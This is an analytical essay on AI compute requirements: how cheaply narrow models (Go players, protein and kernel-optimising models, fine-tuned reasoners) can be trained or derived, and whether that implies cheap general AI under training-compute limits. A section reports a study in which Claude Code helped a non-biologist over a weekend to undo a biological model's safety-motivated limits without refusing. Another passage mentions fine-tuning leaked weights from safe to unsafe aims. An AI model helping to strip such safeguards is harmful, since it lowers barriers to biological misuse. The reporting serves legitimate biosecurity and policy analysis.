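These are rough estimates. Small networks often leave much of a chip idle, which is why STORM took nearly half an hour rather than a few minutes. For the same reason, the totals based on chip-hours are probably too high. Some of the larger models might also need more memory than a gaming card has. Even if the estimates are off by a factor of three, every model in the table could still be trained within a month on sixteen H100s.

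### Where training outgrows a small cluster

A narrow model can need much more compute as it improves, so a patient hobbyist could train a superhuman Go program but not the best one in the world. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* covers only the first strong version of KataGo, and volunteers later trained the program much further. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that the newest version at the time had taken at least 15,881 V100-days, about thirty times as much as the 2019 run. Under the table's assumptions, that is 7 × 10²² operations, which would take four months on sixteen H100s or 22 years on a gaming card.

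Models that predict how proteins and other molecules fit together also take a lot of computing power to train. Pandit and colleagues estimate that training Boltz-2 on sixteen L4 GPUs would take almost two years. H100s are several times faster, so sixteen of them would probably need a few months.

The largest biology models need more than a small cluster. xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model with 100 billion parameters, took about 6 × 10²³ operations on 768 A100s in the first half of 2023. That is six times the reporting threshold that a US order set for biological models later that year. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* notes that the model beat smaller ones on most benchmark tasks, so the additional compute did improve performance. Sixteen H100s would need three years to train it. Renting enough chips to finish sooner would cost about $750,000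 at $1.80 per chip-hour, which a company or a well-funded laboratory could afford but most individuals could not.

Such large runs are unusual. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has collected 361 biology models, with compute estimates for 163. Of these 163, 66 are language models for proteins or DNA and RNA, and 97 are more specialised models, such as AlphaFold, that predict particular properties. Even within biology, the broader models used more training compute, with the top language models using about ten times as much as the top specialised ones. Breadth may not be the only reason, since language models can learn from billions of raw sequences, while a structure predictor has far fewer solved structures to learn from.

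In early 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown by a factor of 8 to 10 per year over the previous six years. *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) used a larger dataset and found that most of this growth came before 2021 and then slowed. Since then, training compute has grown by a factor of about 3.7 per year for the top protein language models and about 2.2 for the top specialised models. These rates are very uncertain. They are based on the four largest models at any time, and the specialised models appear to grow faster if the ten largest are counted instead.

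The best biology models may therefore be moving out of reach of small clusters, since even the slower rate of 2.2 times per year becomes a factor of ten in three years. But Emyx suggests that someone can match last year's protein design tool with fewer chips than its developers used. That is enough for step 2 if last year's tool is already dangerous.

### Data, measurements and skill

In biology, a developer can run out of useful data before running out of compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* describes more than 300 models with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters. When trained on a standard database of protein sequences, larger models of one type brought diminishing returns, and models of another type tended to memorise the data. The researchers had to add sequences from environmental samples to make the data more varied. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*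 (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) also reports diminishing returns from larger models and a plateau in the training loss.

Raw protein sequences are plentiful. Epoch AI counted about 7 billion in public databases in early 2024, roughly ten times as many as the best models had used. Experimental results are much scarcer. The main database of measured protein structures held about 213,000 entries and was growing by only 6.5% per year, and detailed information on protein function exists for only a small part of the known sequences. By renting more chips, a company can double its computing power faster than researchers can double the number of measured structures.

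A model that is cheap to train can still depend heavily on laboratory work. STORM trained in half an hour, but it used 1.7 million binding measurements that laboratories around the world had already made and published. When Pandit and colleagues tested it on ALPK1, a protein that was not in the training data, its predictions had almost no correlation with the measurements. The predictions improved substantially after the researchers trained it further on measurements of 80 molecules. This extra training took very little computing, but it required laboratory tests of those 80 molecules first.

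The same problem would affect a model for designing a pathogen worse than any known one. No simulator can reliably predict how such a pathogen would spread through a population, and few laboratories can safely measure how dangerous variants behave. More chips would not supply those measurements, and a limit on chips would not keep the data from someone who already had it.

Training a model also takes skill, which the training figures don't include. Golchinfar and colleagues abandoned two designs for their DOOM player, both of which ended up treating every situation alike, before a third worked. Straka and colleagues used 20 chip-days on 20 one-day experiments to test a single technique, compared with 28 chip-days for their final player. A novice would probably waste more runs than these researchers did, and might not recognise why a run had failed.

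Published code makes this much easier for later developers. Wu released KataGo's code, and several people used it to train Go programs to strong amateur level on single graphics cards within days. AI agents may take over more of the work. *HyPLM Technical Report* (2026) presents a protein language model trained by an AI research agent, Hyra 2.0. The model matched two others of similar size at predicting the effects of mutations, using between an eighth and a fifth of their training data. As such agents improve, a lack of skill will probably become a weaker barrier than a lack of data, because an agent can test network designs on a computer but needs a laboratory to measure anything new.

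### Where the step holds

Step 2 holds most clearly for games and puzzles, where the rules are exact and practice examples are very easy to generate. One gaming graphics card can train some superhuman players in a few months, and sixteen H100s can train others in about a week. None of these models is dangerous, so they support the claim about cost but not the argument as a whole.

The same is true of many models that predict or design proteins and drug molecules, provided that public databases cover the cases the user cares about. RFdiffusion3 is the most relevant example because it is a real design tool and was trained on exactly sixteen chips. The largest biological language models are too large to train on a cluster of that size, although they are still far cheaper to train than frontier chatbots.

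It is harder to judge what it would take to train a specialised model for software. Running a program can often confirm that a flaw is real, so a model could practise finding flaws and receive an exact score, much as a Go program does. But programs deal with every kind of subject, and understanding them may depend on many simpler skills, as in the artificial task that Michaud and colleagues devised. They note that developers today usually make a specialised model by fine-tuning a general one, so the low cost of fine-tuning is a poor guide to the cost of training from scratch.

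It remains unproven that a specialised model trained from scratch could design a new pathogen, the task where a narrow model could do the most harm. The training would probably fit on modest hardware, since training comparable protein models does. Whether the model would work depends on measurements that may not exist, and a limit on training compute does not affect those measurements.

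## Specialised models derived from larger general ones

Most developers make a specialised model by adapting a general one that another company has already paid to train. In March 2026, for example, reports appeared that the software company Cursor had built its new programming model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot confirmed the reports in a reply that the programmer Simon Willison reprinted. Cursor did substantial further training, but other developers have made specialised models with a few dollars' worth of computing.

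### How developers adapt a general model

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model. The developer collects examples of the task, such as questions with good answers. The model predicts each answer one token at a time, and the training software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Pre-training works the same way but uses trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning costs much less because it uses only thousands or millions of examples.

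Fine-tuning needs few operations but a lot of memory. For every parameter, the software must store the current value, the latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections, which usually takes about 16 bytes. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 130 gigabytes, far more than a gaming card holds.

Low-rank adaptation reduces the memory by leaving the original parameters alone. A language model's parameters are arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose one of them, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The developer freezes W and trains two thin matrices: B, with 4,096 rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and 4,096 columns. The adapted model then uses

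W′ = W + BA

The rank, r, is small. If r is 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The software stores corrections only for B and A, so a model with 8 billion parameters can fit on a good gaming card. The number of operations falls by only about a third, because every example still has to pass through the whole model.

Distillation uses a larger model, the teacher, to produce training examples for a smaller one, the student. The teacher answers questions, and the student learns to reproduce the answers. A developer who has the teacher's parameters can also train the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which carries more information than the text. But the text is often enough, and a developer can buy it from a company that keeps the teacher's parameters private.

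### A reasoning model for a few tens of dollars

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to make a language model reason at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 did. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and used one of Google's Gemini models to generate reasoning and an answer for each. They chose 1,000 varied questions, most of them too hard for two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight general model with 32 billion parameters, on the 1,000 examples. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars.

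The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when software made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. An early version of o1 scored 45% and the full version 74%. The competition has only 30 problems, so a difference of a few points means little.

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the ability to reason was "already present" in the Qwen model and that fine-tuning only activated it. Their examples fit this explanation, because an automatic grader judged only 54% of the answers correct, which would make them a poor source of new mathematics. Training on all 59,029 examples also took 394 H100-hours instead of 7, without substantially improving the results.

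The choice of teacher also mattered. A week later, the researchers replaced Gemini's reasoning with that of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, and kept the same 1,000 questions. The score on the 2025 competition rose from 27% to 50%. So s1's knowledge, and probably most of its reasoning ability, came from Qwen, and it learned how to use them from the teacher.

### Little Dragon

Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Little Dragon*, made a much narrower specialised model. Little Dragon, published in October 2026, speeds up kernels, the small programs that do a graphics chip's arithmetic. A compiler, which turns a program into machine instructions, can rearrange a kernel in many ways, such as dividing the work into different blocks or moving data into faster memory. These changes affect each other, so some compilers search for a good combination by trial and error. Little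 Dragon instead writes a complete list of changes in one go.

The base model was Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from ByteDance, which produced no correct kernels when asked to optimise one from scratch. Tang and colleagues ran a search-based compiler on 54,116 different computing tasks and kept the best solutions it found. This gave them 108,594 examples, some for optimising a kernel from scratch and others for improving a partly optimised one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote the explanations for the solutions.

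After fine-tuning the model on these examples, Tang and colleagues trained it further with reinforcement learning. The model generated eight solutions to each problem, and the software compiled and ran them, rewarding correct kernels and giving a bonus for fast ones. The researchers measured the kernels' speed on H100s but do not say how many chips they used for training.

In a test on 116 new kernels, 77.69% of Little Dragon's attempts were correct and more than ten times as fast as the compiler's default version. The figure was 36.96% for the best general model, Anthropic's Opus 5, and 14.55% for Kimi K3. Little Dragon could outperform K3, its teacher, because the solutions came from the compiler and K3 supplied only the commentary. Fine-tuning alone brought Little Dragon to 64.98%, so most of its ability came from the recorded searches.

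The test favoured Little Dragon in several ways. The general models had to write a complete kernel in the compiler's language, while Little Dragon only had to list changes in a format designed for it. In a second test, on improving partly optimised kernels, all the models had to use Little Dragon's format, which the others had not been trained on. The models also couldn't use the results of one attempt to improve the next, whereas a programmer using Opus 5 would normally let it time the kernel and try again. Tang and colleagues tested one compiler and one type of chip, and checked each kernel's results on a single random input. Little Dragon's advantage is large under these conditions but may not extend to other chips or compilers.

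Other small specialised models also do best on familiar problems. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) used low-rank adaptation to train fourteen models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Each took between 3 and 49 hours to train on one A100 GPU. For new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion that had been fine-tuned on the same data. For new experiments, the larger models were clearly better, and the spread in prediction error among eight comparable models was about nine times as wide as for familiar experiments.

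Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, fine-tuned models with 400 million parameters to judge which of two answers is better. On mathematics and programming, the specialist scored 91.2%, compared with 90.6% for a model with 70 billion parameters. The comparison is rough because the small model saw both answers together, which the standard test doesn't allow. On ordinary conversation, the small specialist scored 78.8% and the larger model 89.7%. Pan also tried to merge the specialists by averaging their parameters, but the merged model did not perform well in every area.

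### Adding up the compute

The compute behind a derived specialist has at least three parts:

total = specialist's own training + base model's training + teacher's outputs

s1's 1,000 training examples contain 4.7 million tokens. The model went through them five times, according to *m1* (2025), which used the same settings to make medical models. By the 6ND formula, this fine-tuning took 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2.35 × 10⁷, or about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says the base model was trained on 18 trillion tokens. That training took 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.8 × 10¹³, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 700,000 times as many as the fine-tuning.

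Generating the teacher's outputs took less computation, because running a model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token. Google has not published the size of the Gemini model. If it used 100 billion parameters per token, generating the reasoning for all 59,029 questions took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. That would be much less than training the base model took, but several times as much as the fine-tuning.

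Little Dragon's base model has 8.2 billion parameters and was trained on 6 trillion tokens, according to *Seed-Coder* (2025). Tang and colleagues do not give the length of their examples, so the table assumes 10,000 tokens each, for Little Dragon's training and for Kimi K3's work on the explanations. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. The estimate for its training assumes 15.5 trillion tokens, the number *Kimi K2* (2025) gives for an earlier Moonshot model.

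| Operations | s1 | Little Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's own training | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Base model's training | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²³ |
| Teacher's outputs | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Teacher's own training | not published | 10²⁵ |

Even if the assumptions are wrong by a factor of ten, the base model accounts for nearly all of the training compute in the first three rows. Sixteen H100s could train either specialist from its base model in less than a day, but they would need a year and a half to train Seed-Coder and 17 years to train the Qwen model.

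It is debatable how much of the large model's training compute to count towards the specialist. Alibaba and ByteDance would have trained their models anyway, and if thousands of developers build on the same one, each developer's share is small. Dividing the compute this way is sensible for judging whether specialists are worth building. But someone still has to complete the large training run first, so s1 and Little Dragon are not evidence that their abilities can be achieved without one.

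The table also leaves out some of the inherited work. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that most of what developers spend on computing for research goes on other work, such as experiments and failed attempts. Seed-Coder's developers also relied on an earlier DeepSeek model to grade 222,066 files of code. They then trained a smaller model to imitate the grades and used it to filter the rest of their data.

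The compiler searches that produced Little Dragon's training data may have taken more machine time than the training itself. Three searches that Tang and colleagues timed took 29, 50 and 171 minutes. If all the searches averaged half an hour, they took 27,000 hours in total, while the operations in the table would take about 300 hours on one H100.

### Whether one skill can be separated from the rest

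Fine-tuning adds a skill without reliably removing the others, so s1 is still a general language model. A developer who wanted a narrow model would have to train one from scratch or remove capabilities from a general one.

In the parity experiment by Michaud and colleagues, networks learned a hard task only if they were also trained on its easier parts, which suggests why training from scratch can fail. One explanation is that the network's first layer solves the four easy tasks and its second layer combines the answers, so the network never has to process all 16 positions at once. Networks with one hidden layer succeeded in 19 of 40 cases, compared with 27 for those with two, and learned much more slowly.

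The simplest way to cut a model down is pruning, which deletes the neurons that matter least to the skill the developer wants. Michaud and colleagues tried this on small networks that had learned two families of parity tasks. The two families often shared neurons. Even after the heaviest pruning the wanted skill could survive, a little further training often brought back part of the unwanted skill too. The result depended on the random numbers each network started from, and in some networks the skills separated cleanly.

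The researchers got better results by first training the network further on the wanted task, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero unless the task needed them. They could then prune more neurons, and the unwanted skill did not return.

One experiment compared three ways of making a small network that recognises only even handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning a network that recognised all ten digits took less data than distilling from it or training from scratch. Pruning was also the only method that consistently worked with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

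For language models, Michaud and colleagues chose predicting Python code as the narrow task. They pruned a Llama model with about a billion parameters and retrained what was left. For a given size and amount of data, this worked much better than training a new model from scratch or distilling one from a larger Llama, which passes on the larger model's outputs but not its parameters.

However, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least useful for Python. Either the model has no separate set of Python neurons or the method could not find them. The researchers did not test what else the pruned models could do, so they may have made a smaller general model instead of a narrow one. They call this result tentative and note that better pruning methods might separate skills more cleanly.

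Michaud and colleagues think that whether developers can extract strong specialists from a general model depends on what makes the model general. Developers should be able to do so if the model has learned a large collection of separate skills, but if its abilities come from a single algorithm, a narrow model may never be as good.

### A non-biologist with a coding agent

Adapting a base model takes skill, but coding agents can now supply some of it. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes an experiment that GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published in April 2026. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's Claude Code to adapt an open-weight biological model whose developers had limited its abilities for safety reasons. The work took one weekend and cost about $760, and Claude Code never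 refused to help.

The adapted model improved clearly on the data it had trained on, but its improvement on new data was smaller and not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues judge the present risk low because other public models already do better. They had no comparison group, and they could use published code that earlier researchers lacked. The experiment is good evidence that someone who knows AI no longer needs to know biology to adapt such a model, but it does not show that a complete novice could do it.

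The agent did not have to produce new biological data, which can cost far more than training a model. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 today, while the database it was trained on cost about $12 billion to build. They recommend controlling access to new datasets on dangerous pathogens.

### What a limit on general training would change

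No practical limit on training compute would cover fine-tuning. The s1 run took about one two-millionth of the EU's threshold.

A limit could still reduce the supply of new base models and teachers. A treaty limit of 10²⁴ operations would have prohibited s1's base model but allowed Little Dragon's. Both base models are below the EU and California thresholds.

Open-weight models that people have already downloaded would stay available even if general AI systems were restricted, because nobody can recall the copies. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that American companies generally keep the parameters of their best models on private servers. In *Kimi K3* (2026), however, Moonshot AI promised the full weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter model by 27 July, and the technology news site The Decoder has since reported their release.

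Some released models are too large for a small group to adapt. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of sixteen H100s. But the group could generate training examples with K3 by paying a company that runs it, then use them to fine-tune a smaller model.

After a limit took effect, developers could still make specialists from existing models, using better data and methods. These specialists would probably fall furthest behind on unfamiliar problems, such as designing a pathogen unlike any known one. Oh and Gobet's larger models kept their lead on unfamiliar problems. A limit would make less difference to tasks like Little Dragon's, where software can find and check solutions and a better base model might add little.

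## Whether cheap narrow models show that general systems will be cheap

According to Step 3, the low cost of narrow models is a sign that general systems will also become cheap to train. This may be a poor reason to expect cheap general systems, even if they eventually become cheap.

### What cheap specialists are evidence of

An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

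new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that people will one day train general systems on modest hardware. If that is going to happen, cheap narrow models very probably exist already, say with a 95% chance. If general systems stay expensive, cheap narrow models are still very likely, say with a 90% chance, because a Go program doesn't need to know chemistry or case law. Finding out that narrow models are cheap therefore raises the 30% only to 31%. An observation twice as likely in the first case as in the second would have raised it to 46%. The figures are invented, but any two chances that are close together give a similar result.

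More examples of narrow models that run on modest hardware add little evidence that general systems will too. Ten such models would be much better evidence than one if each were an independent test, but most of them need little computing power for the same few reasons, such as exact rules, small inputs and clean data. These are properties of the tasks, so improving a Go program would not give them to a general system.

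Better training methods can carry over from one task to another, so they give some support to the inference from narrow models to general ones. Of the ninefold speed-up in KataGo's training, a factor of about 3.5 came from methods that were not specific to Go. These might help elsewhere, though Wu designed them for programs that learn by playing against themselves. Training a model at the EU's threshold on sixteen H100s within a year would require a far larger speed-up, by a factor of 50. Direct measurements of how quickly general models are getting cheaper are much better evidence than KataGo's speed-up.

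### Chess on a phone

In August 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a phone with a 528-megahertz processor, won the Mercosur Cup, a chess tournament in Buenos Aires. It won nine games and drew one, finishing ahead of grandmasters, according to *Mercosur Cup 2009*, a page from HIARCS, which made the program's chess engine. Its performance rating, an estimate of playing strength based only on those ten games, was 2938, higher than Garry Kasparov's peak rating. The tournament was one of the few that still admitted computers, according to ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009). Ten games are too few for a precise rating, and the runner-up was rated only 2406, but the phone was clearly playing at a very high level.

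ChatGPT appeared thirteen years later, and training GPT-4 took roughly 10²⁵ operations. At one operation per clock cycle, the phone would have needed about 600 million years to do that many. Cheap superhuman chess programs existed for more than a decade before any general system did, and the first general systems were among the most expensive programs ever made. Anyone who applied step 3 to the phone in 2009 would have wrongly expected general systems to be cheap too.

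The example is about running a program more than training one, since chess engines of that time relied mainly on search and on rules that programmers had written. But it shows why a narrow success can be misleading. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people are bad at chess. Magnus Carlsen is very good for a human, but writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. Evolution prepared people for walking and seeing, which feel easy but are hard to program. How hard people find a task is thus a poor guide to how much computation a machine needs for it, and a program that beats the world champion may be far from able to find its way around a building.

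Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in a 2018 interview that people used to think chess needed all of their intelligence, but that a brain much smaller than an insect's would be enough to play it better than any human. Science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, he said, but nobody knows how much better. A mind no smarter than a crow might conceivably beat people at science if someone designed it for that. Such a mind would have enormous effects while needing little computing power. Because it would still be a specialist, it would support step 1, on the danger of narrow models, but would not affect step 3.

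In a 2021 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that ordinary training can produce strong abilities without much general intelligence. Ngo thought it would be odd if the research ability of such systems got stuck in the small gap between a dull person and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that it would get stuck below the dull person's level. They were discussing GPT-3, and language models have since become far more useful in science. GPT-5, for example, designed 36,000 laboratory experiments. But GPT-5 is a large general model, so its success doesn't settle whether a small specialist could do the same.

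### The argument from the brain

The human brain is a much better reason to expect general systems that run on modest hardware. It uses about 20 watts, a thousandth of what sixteen H100s draw, and it can learn to do science, run a company or play chess. Some physical process therefore produces general intelligence on very little power. It is less clear that people will discover how, or that graphics chips could do it as efficiently as neurons.

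Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, tried to turn this into a number. Byrnes puts a 75% chance on one high-end gaming computer of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, being enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. "Human-level" is a demanding standard here, because it means doing science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate also assumes that developers have had about three years to improve the method after it became widely known. It goes like this:

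1. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and on average a signal crosses each one between 0.1 and 1 times per second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals per second.
2. Each signal is worth about one arithmetic operation. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on the brain's computing power Byrnes started from, allowed for anything from 1 to 100.
3. A program that used the brain's methods directly would need far fewer operations than one that simulated its neurons. In the same way, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Byrnes puts this saving at perhaps a factor of 100, and admits to offering no justification for it.

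Byrnes concludes that 10¹⁴ operations per second is a very conservative upper limit. The RTX 4090 can perform about that many (8.3 × 10¹³).

The memory estimate is less certain. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which the card could hold and read 100 times per second. A reader then pointed to people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes but kept the headline estimate. That much information would not fit on the card, and reading all of it would take a tenth of a second. Byrnes doubts that a mind needs to consult everything it knows for each thought, since people often need to be reminded of things they know.

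Another reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that a graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. Most synapses in the brain are silent at any moment, so a card running a brain-like network could be much slower than the comparison suggests. The third step in Byrnes's estimate may allow for this slowdown, but only if the unexplained factor of 100 is about right.

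Other people's estimates are far higher. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second for a human-level AI five years after the first one. That is about 750 H100s at the speeds assumed earlier. Byrnes suspects that the forecasters were imagining a giant language model, and notes that their question set a lower standard. Byrnes worries most about a similar possibility, that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with sheer computing power for years afterwards.

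Yudkowsky has made a stronger claim with less support. He wrote that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that human researchers might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knew of no written justification for either figure and noted that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory. Yudkowsky didn't know whether people would take a hundred years or a thousand to get close. On that timescale, the claim has little bearing on a rule governments might adopt this decade, even if it is true.

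The two also disagree about the evidence. Yudkowsky rejects estimates based on the brain, and told Ngo that they are like predicting an AI's electricity use from the energy a human body uses. The two amounts depend on so many unrelated details that knowing one barely helps to predict the other. If he is right, the best numerical argument for cheap general AI fails, but that doesn't make such AI any less likely. Neither of them infers from cheap narrow models that general systems will be cheap.

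### Running a system and training one

Byrnes's 75% is about running a system that already exists, while a limit on training runs applies to creating one. A reader raised this objection under the original post, arguing that a law restricting training would mainly delay human-level AI until someone could train it covertly with modest resources, and that this could take a long time.

Byrnes answered "Hmm, maybe", and said running costs would still matter if the trained parameters leak and someone can then change the system's aims from safe to unsafe, for example by fine-tuning it. Byrnes expects leaks sooner or later. Both conditions are plausible, given how cheaply developers already adapt open-weight models. But they apply only after someone has completed the expensive training run. The reply is therefore a reason to prevent the first such run everywhere, and it does not show that a limit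 on training would fail.

Byrnes also thinks that training could take little computation. By age twenty, a competent engineer's brain has been active for about twenty times as long as it is in one year of work. For language models, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested that the ratio of training to a year's work might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference.

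The compute needed to train a general system depends heavily on which ratio applies. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, it performs about 6 × 10²² in twenty years. Sixteen H100s could perform that many in four months and a gaming card could in twenty years, so a university group could train such a system. With a ratio of 300 million, the same assumption about the brain gives a total of about 10³⁰ operations, which is 100,000 times the EU's threshold, and nobody could train that system today.

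By 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes had settled on the low end, expecting training to take a couple of weeks and a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. This would require a new kind of learning algorithm, because Byrnes does not expect language models to reach human-level AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a clumsy version would come first. It might need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, and someone would run it on a large cluster. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

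Another commenter supported Greenblatt, arguing that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's method is probably a collection of separate improvements that researchers could also find one at a time. Byrnes answered that a partial copy of the brain would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until the work was nearly finished. He may be right, but nobody has seen the algorithm he is making this claim about.

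### Why breadth costs data and parameters

The known ways of building general systems give a less encouraging picture. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of training several hundred language models of different sizes:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the model's average error in predicting text. N and D are its parameters and training tokens, as before, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. A and B are constants. The estimated exponents are small, about 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b, so improvement is slow. To halve the error above E, a developer needs about 8 times as many parameters and 12 times as many tokens. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so this takes about 90 times as much compute.

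The formula describes models trained on a broad mixture of text, and a simple calculation shows why the mixture matters. Suppose that learning one subject to a given standard takes n parameters and d tokens, and therefore 6nd operations. If a developer wants one model to learn k subjects that have nothing in common, it needs kn parameters and kd tokens. The cost is then

6 × kn × kd = k² × 6nd

The general model for a hundred subjects takes 10,000 times as much compute as one specialist, while a hundred separate specialists take only 100 times as much. The general model takes more because every token passes through all its parameters, including those irrelevant to that token.

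The calculation exaggerates how much compute breadth requires, because real subjects have a lot in common. Texts on chemistry and case law share a grammar, and practice in one kind of reasoning can help with another. Developers can also reduce compute by sending each token through only a small part of the network, as Moonshot does in Kimi K3. If subjects were unrelated, perfect routing would bring the compute down from k² to k. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), this design reduces compute only two- or threefold in practice. That may mean that much of what a language model learns is shared between subjects, in which case breadth never required as much compute as the calculation implies.

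A few researchers have tried to state the cost of breadth as a law. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, trained a model with 37.5 million parameters to do one engineering calculation, the bending of beams, using examples from a reliable solver. It predicts the text of such calculations almost perfectly and is useless for anything else. They conjecture that for a fixed computing budget B, reliability R and breadth C obey

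R × C ≤ f(B)

where f grows with the budget. They have no proof, and a model that reproduces a solver's output is an easy case. The conjecture also ignores the help that one subject can give another, as the easier tasks did in the experiment by Michaud and colleagues.

Byrnes would dispute the whole approach, because different learning algorithms follow different curves and a formula fitted to today's language models need not hold for a better algorithm. Byrnes thinks the important ability is working things out without already knowing them. Broad knowledge may require a lot of data, but a system that could learn any subject when needed would not have to store them all. Much of the disagreement about step 3 is therefore about what generality is. If it is a large stock of separate knowledge and skills, it will probably stay more expensive than any one of them, whereas a single compact method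 of learning could be cheap. A Go program contains no sign of such a method.

Most general work also lacks the exact scoring that let models learn games with little computing power. No simulator can start a company a million times, and someone who starts a real one may wait years for a result and still find it hard to tell which decisions were good.

Some parts of general work can be scored exactly. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program's tests, and Little Dragon learned partly from such rewards. But it started from a base model that had already taken far more compute. Byrnes compares the future learner to AlphaZero, which learned from scratch. The comparison is weakest on scoring, because AlphaZero always had the rules of the game. Still, children learn without exact scores, so the brain remains the best reason to think that a general learner can too.

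### Joining specialists into one system

Step 3 might still hold if enough cheap specialists together amounted to a general system. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for work on nanotechnology, described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems would each do a limited job, in place of one all-purpose agent. Because some of those jobs would be developing new services, the collection could take on almost any task, although no single system could.

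Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, go further and reject generality as a goal. They argue that human intelligence only seems general because people can't see what they are unable to do. They want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any task they can do and also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns something new. They recommend building the strongest possible specialists, with different systems for folding proteins and folding laundry, and combining specialists where necessary.

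Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. The distinction matters for cost because one of the main arguments in the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues is the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats all others when every possible problem counts equally. But a general AI system only needs to handle the problems people have, and those share a great deal of structure.

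Even if the case for specialists is right, it supports step 3 less than it seems to. A system that can quickly learn any useful task is general in the ordinary sense, whatever its designers call it. Goldfeder and colleagues would give such a system broad background knowledge by training it on large amounts of unlabelled data, as today's expensive models are trained. They also accept that methods that can take advantage of more compute tend to outperform others.

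Training a thousand specialists to join into one system would take 10²⁴ operations in total if each used as much compute as the Generals.io player. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold, or five years on sixteen H100s. But each specialist would need a simulator or a clean dataset, and many jobs have neither.

A system built from specialists also needs a coordinator to break an unfamiliar problem into parts, choose a specialist for each, and notice when the answers don't fit together. That work can involve any subject, so it calls for a general system. In the software search by De Wachter and colleagues, for instance, a small model ranked the code, and stronger agents and people did most of the rest. The combined system costs at least as much to run as the cheapest adequate coordinator. If a small general model could coordinate well enough, that would be real evidence for step 3, but the evidence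 would come from the general model rather than the narrow ones.

People can coordinate the narrow models instead. Ngo made a related point to Yudkowsky, that humans will fill in whatever gaps AI systems leave. A skilled team with a dozen good specialist models could do things that neither the team nor the models could do alone, including harmful things. This makes misuse a more serious worry, but it does not produce a general system that could escape its operators' control, because the operators provide the general ability.

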